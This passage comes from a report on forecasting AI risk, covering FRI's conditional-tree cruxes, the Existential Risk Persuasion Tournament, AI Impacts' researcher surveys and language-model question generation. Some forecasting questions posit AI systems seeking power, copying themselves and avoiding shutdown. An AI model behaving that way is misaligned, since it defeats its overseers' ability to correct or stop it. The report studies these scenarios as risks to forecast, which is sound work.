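| | Probability of the risk | Expected Brier score |
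|---|---|---|
| Before the crux resolves | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 |
| If the crux comes true | 30% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210 |
| If the crux does not come true | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Average after the crux resolves | | 0.2 × 0.210 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080 |

This crux reduces the expected error by 0.010. The largest possible reduction is 0.090, from a question whose answer would settle the outcome, so the crux achieves about 11% of the maximum. FRI's logarithmic formula gives about 14% for the same numbers.

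The two scores differ much more when the risk is tiny. One superforecaster in the study put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance that the question about AI locking people out would resolve "yes" at 0.5%, but would have raised the extinction risk to 10% if it did. This question scores 25% of the maximum with the logarithmic formula but only about 5% with squared error. Whether the list favours unlikely but dramatic events therefore depends partly on the formula.

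### The questions that ranked highest

The table shows some of the average scores, as a percentage of the maximum. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%. An "aligned" AI system reliably pursues the goals people intend it to have.

| Question and resolution year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the global response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat (2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
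| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, housing or other basics (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts say an extinction-level pathogen is possible and could soon be cheap to make (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
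| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both very capable and apparently aligned (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (2040, from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

FRI also asked the superforecasters about ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. The highest score among these, 0.28%, went to a question about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Questions about AI-made films and chess scored 0.00%. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. Among later questions, they were eleven times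 as informative, but the difference was not significant.

The comparison was biased towards the interview questions. FRI had picked most of them from a pool of 75 because they scored well in the first round, where some of the scores came from the same eight superforecasters, while it picked the platform questions for their popularity. It also included two interview questions chosen at random from the lower-ranked half of the pool. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best platform questions. Interviews followed by careful filtering can therefore produce better questions, but an hour-long expert interview alone does not guarantee a good one. Platforms also have other aims, since people often forecast an event because they care about the event itself.

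Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about visible harm, and experts preferred questions about alignment. They disagreed most about the question of whether the world would still lack a capable, aligned AI system in 2070. The experts thought a yes would make extinction more likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction slightly less likely, perhaps because they took it as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI at all. The experts also found questions resolving by 2030 much less informative than later ones, scoring them at 0.63% on average against 5.9%, which limits how much early warning such questions can give a government.

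All these rankings are fragile. The superforecaster who gave the 25% score pulled the average for that question up to 3.55%; the other seven averaged about 0.5%. In the one-minute round months earlier, that person's answers had implied a score of 1.8%. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick scores and their considered ones was practically zero (0.03). The question about deep learning revenue scored zero with every superforecaster in the quick round but came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Scores for the later questions looked far more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, but a single extreme answer to the question about a million deaths had raised its average in both rounds.

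FRI's colleagues were also poor at guessing the experts' views. On the 2030 questions, they tended to give higher ratings to the questions the experts rated lower, so the shortlist may have left out questions the experts would have valued. After FRI corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions' average scores differed by a statistically significant amount.

Conditional forecasts are hard to make. Superforecasters often first gave impossible answers, rating extinction together with the crux as more likely than extinction alone. The survey software flagged these errors and prompted revisions, but a consistent answer can still be little more than a guess. No one knows whether people's views will change as they predict. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again as the 2030 questions resolve.

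### Why near-term questions settled so little

The Forecasting Research Institute's companion study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), tested whether cruxes could bring opposing camps closer to agreement. It followed a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters had disagreed sharply about the risk of human extinction. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two studies are not independent, because the eight superforecasters who scored the conditional tree questions were among these sceptics.

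For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

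One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would give the sceptics the real-world demonstration they wanted, while its absence would reassure the concerned group because it would mean years of progress without these abilities appearing. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong objected that one of the criteria for this finding was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, both popular subjects for forecasting questions, were not strong cruxes.

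FRI also estimated how much the answer to one of its best cruxes would narrow the gap between the two groups. The median pair of participants differed by 22.7 percentage points and could expect the answer to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or roughly 5%.

Part of the explanation is that a forecaster's possible future probabilities have to average out to the current one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and would raise it to 10% after a certain event can't consistently give that event more than a 1.2% chance. A sceptic can therefore expect either a small change or a very small chance of a large one. FRI similarly argues that if one question were likely to settle the whole dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

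The groups also disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030, so rapid progress by then would not show which group was right about the centuries that followed. Both expected AI to surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of extinction or another severe outcome, such as a major fall in population, over the next thousand years.

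These forecasts came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought about what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived on their continents, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasting questions suit factual disagreements and can help with some causal ones, but they can't settle moral ones.

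The sceptics and the concerned may also have been unusually hard to persuade. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had collaborated with their intellectual opponents said someone had changed their mind, 24% said no one had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But those scientists could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

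### Informing a belief or informing a decision

McCaslin and colleagues argue that if the ultimate question matters to current policy, events that help predict it must matter too, in proportion to how strongly they predict it and how likely they are to occur. This does not follow, because an answer can change what a minister believes without changing what she should do.

Suppose the 10% risk in the earlier example is of a disaster costing £100 million, and the minister can prevent it by buying a safeguard for £15 million. If she has to decide now, she should not buy it, because her expected loss without it is only £10 million. If she can wait to see whether the crux comes true, she should buy the safeguard when it does, since the expected loss would then be £30 million, and otherwise accept an expected loss of £5 million. Her average cost would be 0.2 × £15 million + 0.8 × £5 million = £7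 million, which is £3 million less than if she decided now, so the answer is worth £3 million to her.

Now suppose the safeguard costs £4 million. She should buy it whatever the answer is, because even at a 5% risk her expected loss is more than that. The crux is still 11% as informative as the whole truth, but the answer wouldn't change her decision. Nor would it help her if it arrived after she had to decide, or if no safeguard existed.

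The superforecasters' top question fails this kind of test. The superforecasters would certainly worry more about extinction if AI had killed more than a million people and the world had failed to reduce the risk of a repeat. But governments already have reason to prevent such a disaster and should not wait to see whether it happens. The experts' top two questions resolve in 2070, too late for almost any decision a minister now faces.

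These conditional forecasts, like those about a safety law and AI accidents, do not show cause and effect. The experts thought extinction would be more likely if AI shut many people out of basic services by 2030. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader asked why, since such a scare might lead governments to take the danger seriously. FRI replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question, and that this type of harm might not provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned participants in the companion study would have lowered their estimates after a series of deadlier incidents, mostly for the reason the reader gave. FRI did not ask its interviewees whether each event would change the risk or only be evidence about it, so the scores do not show which events a government should try to bring about or prevent.

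The method is more useful for deciding what to monitor. The experts' answers suggest that a government that mainly tracks investment and new AI capabilities may be giving them too much weight, and signs of misalignment too little, when it judges extinction risk. A government can also answer some cruxes years earlier by paying for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it cannot do this for the question about 2070. FRI treats policy as a later step, in which forecasters estimate how much different policies would reduce the risk and what they would cost.

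### Letting language models write the questions

The conditional trees project needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might do some of the work more cheaply. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used such models to generate questions in bulk in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions, with resolution criteria, from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents then checked whether each question was clear, worth forecasting and possible to resolve automatically. Filtering the questions and removing duplicates left 1,499.

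To check the quality, an expert forecaster resolved 100 of the questions by hand. Three could not be resolved properly, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate a failure rate of about 4%, with an uncertainty range of 1% to just over 8%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. The system itself resolved four of the 100 questions incorrectly. In a separate check, forecasters accepted about 75% of 149 sampled questions, dismissed 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. Many of the weaker questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was nearly always no.

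Other projects use similar methods. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that writes up to three questions from each news article. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model removes questions that are unsafe to publish, do not concern a meaningful outcome, or have answers that nobody could verify from public evidence. Such systems can produce clear questions with very little effort, but the news largely determines the subjects. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI.

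Finding a good crux is harder than writing a clear question. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked each model for an event that would resolve within a 30-day window and change the odds. It then compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after each event. This improves on FRI's method in one respect, because it measures how beliefs changed rather than how people expected them to change. But it only works where there is an active market, and the price may have moved because of other news.

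The models wrote resolvable questions 86% to 95% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits of information per question, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the largest price movement in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The study did not include the newest models, and scores correlated closely with general ability, so current systems can probably do better.

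Small differences in wording greatly affected a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders on one market forecast whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken most of the news into account, so the second question scored 0.002 bits.

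Automatically generated cruxes can already help forecasters. When Bosse and colleagues had AI agents break each of 500 questions into three to five smaller ones and research those first, the average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But a person still had to choose the purpose of this work. Dai and colleagues took their ultimate questions from a betting site. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as a secondary quality, because it depends on who is deciding, and they leave questions about the effects of policies to future work. An official who wants useful questions from such a system would first have to specify her decision, her options and her deadline.

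## Surveys of published AI researchers: many experts, lightly selected

The experts in the conditional trees project each gave an interview of about an hour. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs shorter surveys of far more people. It has run four since 2016, polling researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people answered the October 2023 round and took a median of about 16 minutes.

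AI Impacts chooses its survey questions but does little to select who answers them. Its 2023 survey drew participants from everyone with a findable email address who had published the year before at any of five conferences or in one journal. Publishing in these venues requires technical skill but not a forecasting record. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines might outperform people at everything.

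### From four groups to a whole profession

For an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom chose their experts more narrowly. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The table shows each group's median date for a 50% chance of such machines, and the average probability its members gave that the long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe.

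| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
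| **All** | **170 of 549** | **31%** | **2040** | **18%** |

The overall median of 2040 is due to the second group, whose members believed the field should aim directly at general intelligence. They were the most likely to reply and supplied 42% of the answers. Without them, the median would have been between 2048 and 2050. They also thought catastrophe three times as likely as the most cited authors did.

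Inviting a whole profession makes it harder for one enthusiastic group to dominate. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, received 356 answers to its two main questions. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, and 15% of those invited responded. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until 2026.

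### How thousands of answers become one date

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three points to get that person's probability for every year, then averages everyone's curves. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

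News reports often call this date the median researcher's forecast, but the two can differ. If a fifth of respondents think something has practically no chance of happening this century, the other four fifths must give it an average probability of 62.5% before the overall average reaches 50%. Such respondents therefore push the date back. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls.

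### Similar questions, very different dates

The 2023 survey asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their average probability reached 50% in 2047. The survey asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their average probability reached 50% in 2116.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should beat people at every occupation no later than they beat them at every task. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held such different views beforehand. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

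Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go and date that too. The second difference seems the likelier explanation. Someone who has just picked the hardest job they can think of, and decided it will take a century, can hardly say that all jobs will go sooner. The question about tasks did not make anyone look for the hardest case. (The largest group of answers about the last occupation, 91 of them, named jobs in computing and mathematics, which is the respondents' own line of work.)

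Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. A policymaker could easily misread the 69-year gap as the result of firms adopting technology slowly. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for American officials, write that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, in which case 2116 is partly a forecast of adoption, which the survey did not ask about.

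The form of the answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half the respondents in how many years the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10 years, within 20 years and by a later date. A consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve either way. For machines that could do every task, the people who gave dates put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

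Anyone who sees a 50% chance within 17 years must see at least a 50% chance within 20, yet respondents asked about 20 years gave a lower probability on average. Perhaps people asked for a year start from a future they can picture, while people asked for a probability start low because the event is so extraordinary. The same pattern appeared in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. The 2047 figure combines the answers from both halves, and using only one wording would have given officials a date seven years earlier or ten years later.

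The questions about risk show a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control AI systems would cause this outcome. The second question covers only some of the ways that outcome could happen, so its probability should be no higher.

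### How the dates moved

The table gives the years in which the average probability reached 10% and 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The central forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers had changed their minds, since neither the survey's wording nor its wider pool of conferences explains the shift. AI Impacts used the same two versions of the question each time, and even the more cautious half of respondents in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both halves together in 2022. NeurIPS and ICML authors gave almost the same date in 2023 as everyone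 else.

Comparisons with older surveys need more care. Müller and Bostrom asked only for dates, so their estimate of 2040 is best compared with that of the half of the 2023 respondents who also gave dates. That group's estimate was also 2040, but for a much higher bar, since machines had to beat people at every task and not just match a typical person in most professions. This suggests that expectations of AI rose over the decade even though the date stayed the same.

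Forecasts of specific tasks moved much less. The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, even though researchers now expected machines to be able to do every task sooner.

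Mathematics provides the most striking test so far. The 2023 survey first asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents that year expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do this. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median date from the December 2024 round as about 2054. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

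The 28-year gap between the median forecast and the proof is too large to be explained by human input, though the amount of that input is debatable. A median of 2054 leaves some probability for 2026, so one early result does not show that the whole forecast was unreasonable. It does show that a government could not have relied on the median date for planning, even though the subject was close to the respondents' own work and the proof was less than two years away.

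### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If people worried about AI were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried the profession is. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such a bias is probably small. A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size, and a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction.

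Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. That particular bias would make the survey's forecast date too late.

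These checks compare jobs, gender and geography, but people with the same job may still hold different opinions. Better evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They can hardly have joined the survey because of a long-held fear, yet their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%. Committed worriers are therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure, though we still don't know what the majority who didn't respond think.

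AI Impacts paid each respondent $50, or about $138,000 in all. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested inviting a random 4,000 people instead and offering perhaps $100 each. The same money would have paid for about 1,390 answers, a response rate of 35%. For most purposes, a smaller sample with a high response rate is more useful than a larger one with a low rate. AI Impacts accepts that it could learn more about the bias from nonresponse by paying some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with the others.

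### What officials can learn from the answers

The surveys are most reliable as a measure of researchers' opinions, which don't have to be checked against later events. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that could do every task were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of all respondents gave it at least 10%. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

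Officials can use these figures to reject the claims that no serious researcher worries about AI and that the whole profession wants to slow down. AI Impacts rejects the first claim in its defense of the survey. It also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or rush it assumes something about its benefits and harms, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than one person's unstated ones. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim they are accurate. They should prompt more careful analysis, not decisions based on the exact numbers.

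That is a fair defence of asking the questions, but it does little to help officials decide whom to believe. Respondents received the same $50 whether they were right or wrong, and spent a few minutes on subjects that superforecasters might study for days. Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 or 2116 yet, and even forecasts about nearer tasks are hard to judge, because a laboratory may be able to do a task but never try it. AI Impacts also publishes the answers without names, so officials can't find the respondents who expected the mathematical results of 2026 and ask them what comes next.

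## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts and superforecasters on the same questions

In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters worked on the same questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They debated each other, and FRI paid them for accurate forecasts and useful arguments. AI Impacts' respondents, by contrast, answered alone, in minutes, for a flat fee.

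Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for funding in 2021, soon after the philosopher Toby Ord published his estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*. Many people cited Ord's numbers, but they were one person's judgment. Karger explains in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview, that he and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group such questions.

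### How the tournament worked

All participants forecast the main risks for dates up to 2100. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. The tournament had 59 questions, which FRI later counted as 172 because many covered several dates. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, as in the conditional trees project.

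Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts. Next, FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the merged teams saw what other teams had forecast and could revise once more. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

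FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by then. It also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. Neither reward works for a forecast about 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. To predict a careful group's answer, a participant has to think about the question much as the group would. FRI's researchers had tested this method on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than people paid for neither. No one knows whether the same holds for questions about the distant future.

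About 500 people applied to join as experts, and analysts judged them by their publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, made up of people willing to spend four months on the project. According to figures quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement gives a lot of attention to risks from AI. The superforecasters also selected themselves, and three told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

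### What the groups forecast, and how little debate changed it

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these median probabilities from the end of the tournament. The experts in the table are the 29 or 30 who specialised in AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
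| AI-caused extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI-caused extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Before any discussion, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Even this change may not be due to persuasion. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the first and last medians do not describe quite the same people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

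Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Both could accept the geological record as a starting point for estimating natural risks, but AI has no such starting point.

Several participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. They typed comments to near-strangers, sometimes waited more than a week for a reply, and had dozens of other questions to deal with. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, recalls that one expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the discussion got no further. But the sceptics and worried experts in FRI's later project on AI barely converged either, even with video calls, so a better format would probably not have closed the gap.

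Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people have little fear of embarrassment when nobody will check their forecasts for decades, and may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already think. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were.

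Answers to such questions can depend heavily on how they are asked, which is another reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. FRI separately asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between those of the two groups. FRI then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When FRI removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left, so the second answer may be no better than the first. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and may be harder to sway, but when Karger described the test in 2024, FRI had not run it on them or on the experts.

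### Making a decision with two probabilities

An official can still use both numbers without deciding which group to believe. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, and a safeguard would remove a hundredth of the risk. The safeguard is worth £120 billion using the experts' 12%, and about £21 billion using the superforecasters' 2.13%. If it costs £10 billion, the official should buy it whichever group is right. If it costs £50 billion, the choice depends on which group is right, and she should be less confident.

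Karger recommends this kind of check, which matters in practice. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against the risk of engineered pandemics, and the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts Clancy used.

It may also be easier to agree on priorities than on probabilities. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought AI was more neglected. When FRI asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first.

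### The results by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the study of their accuracy, published that September. Four of the questions concerned well-known tests of AI. Three were about MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

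| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

AI improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. They also gave a lower median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, $35 million compared with the experts' $65 million or so. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post from July 2023, cites a leak that put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million, already far above the superforecasters' figure.

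The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did, but still not well. They gave AI a one in twelve chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it a one in 43 chance. A minister who trusted either group would probably not have prepared for it.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

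FRI found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

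### How experts could lead on AI and tie overall

The overall result averages many subjects, and only four of the 38 questions were about AI, so a lead on those four can easily disappear in the average. A rough calculation with the Brier score, where lower is better, illustrates this. If each AI result in the table counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The superforecasters could have cancelled that large lead by scoring only 0.03 better on each of the other 34 questions.

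The comparison also used different experts for different subjects, counting AI specialists' accuracy on AI questions and climate specialists' accuracy on climate questions. Expertise could therefore have helped in one field and not in another despite the overall tie, so the result doesn't show which kind of forecaster an official should consult about AI.

The four AI questions can't settle that either, because they were closely related. Two tested mathematics and three tested language models on written questions, with some overlap, and all four depended on whether AI would keep improving quickly. If progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would probably have been more accurate on all four. The results are therefore closer to one observation than to four. Even if the questions had been unrelated and the groups equally skilled, one group or the other would have led on all four one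 time in eight.

The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI specialists may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, but the climate results suggest that people who devote their careers to a technology may simply tend to expect a lot of it, and AI happened to progress quickly.

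Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, doubted that the experts had much technical knowledge. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he met only a fraction of the participants. He found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more hype, like earlier rounds that had ended in disappointment. If he is right, the experts' advantage may have come less from technical skill than from not assuming the progress was hype.

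Sarma and colleagues describe some supporting evidence from an exercise by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated, so a lack of formal expertise does not fully explain the superforecasters' errors. However, this exercise also included MATH and covered overlapping years, so its results partly reflect the same unexpected progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel later provided a test on a wider set of AI questions.

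The tournament gives governments a moderate reason to prefer AI specialists on the narrow question of how soon AI systems will reach a given benchmark score. The groups made similar forecasts for 2030 on the same three benchmarks, but the experts expected AI to reach those levels sooner.

### Why "no change" was hard to beat

FRI also compared the participants' forecasts with those from two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than either rule.

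This is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions asked about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about things that change slowly. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening. There is a 90% chance that none will happen, in which case always answering "0%" would earn a perfect score and the forecaster would score slightly worse. Yet an official who always assumed 0% would never prepare for any disaster. To show that the forecaster was the better guide, the organisers would need hundreds of such questions, enough for a few of the disasters to occur.

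The comparison is more informative for quantities that change steadily. An official forecasting next year's share of solar power can start with the trend line, and should ask anyone who departs from it to explain why. Foretell's crowd did beat its projections, but it did so as a group and in a pandemic year.

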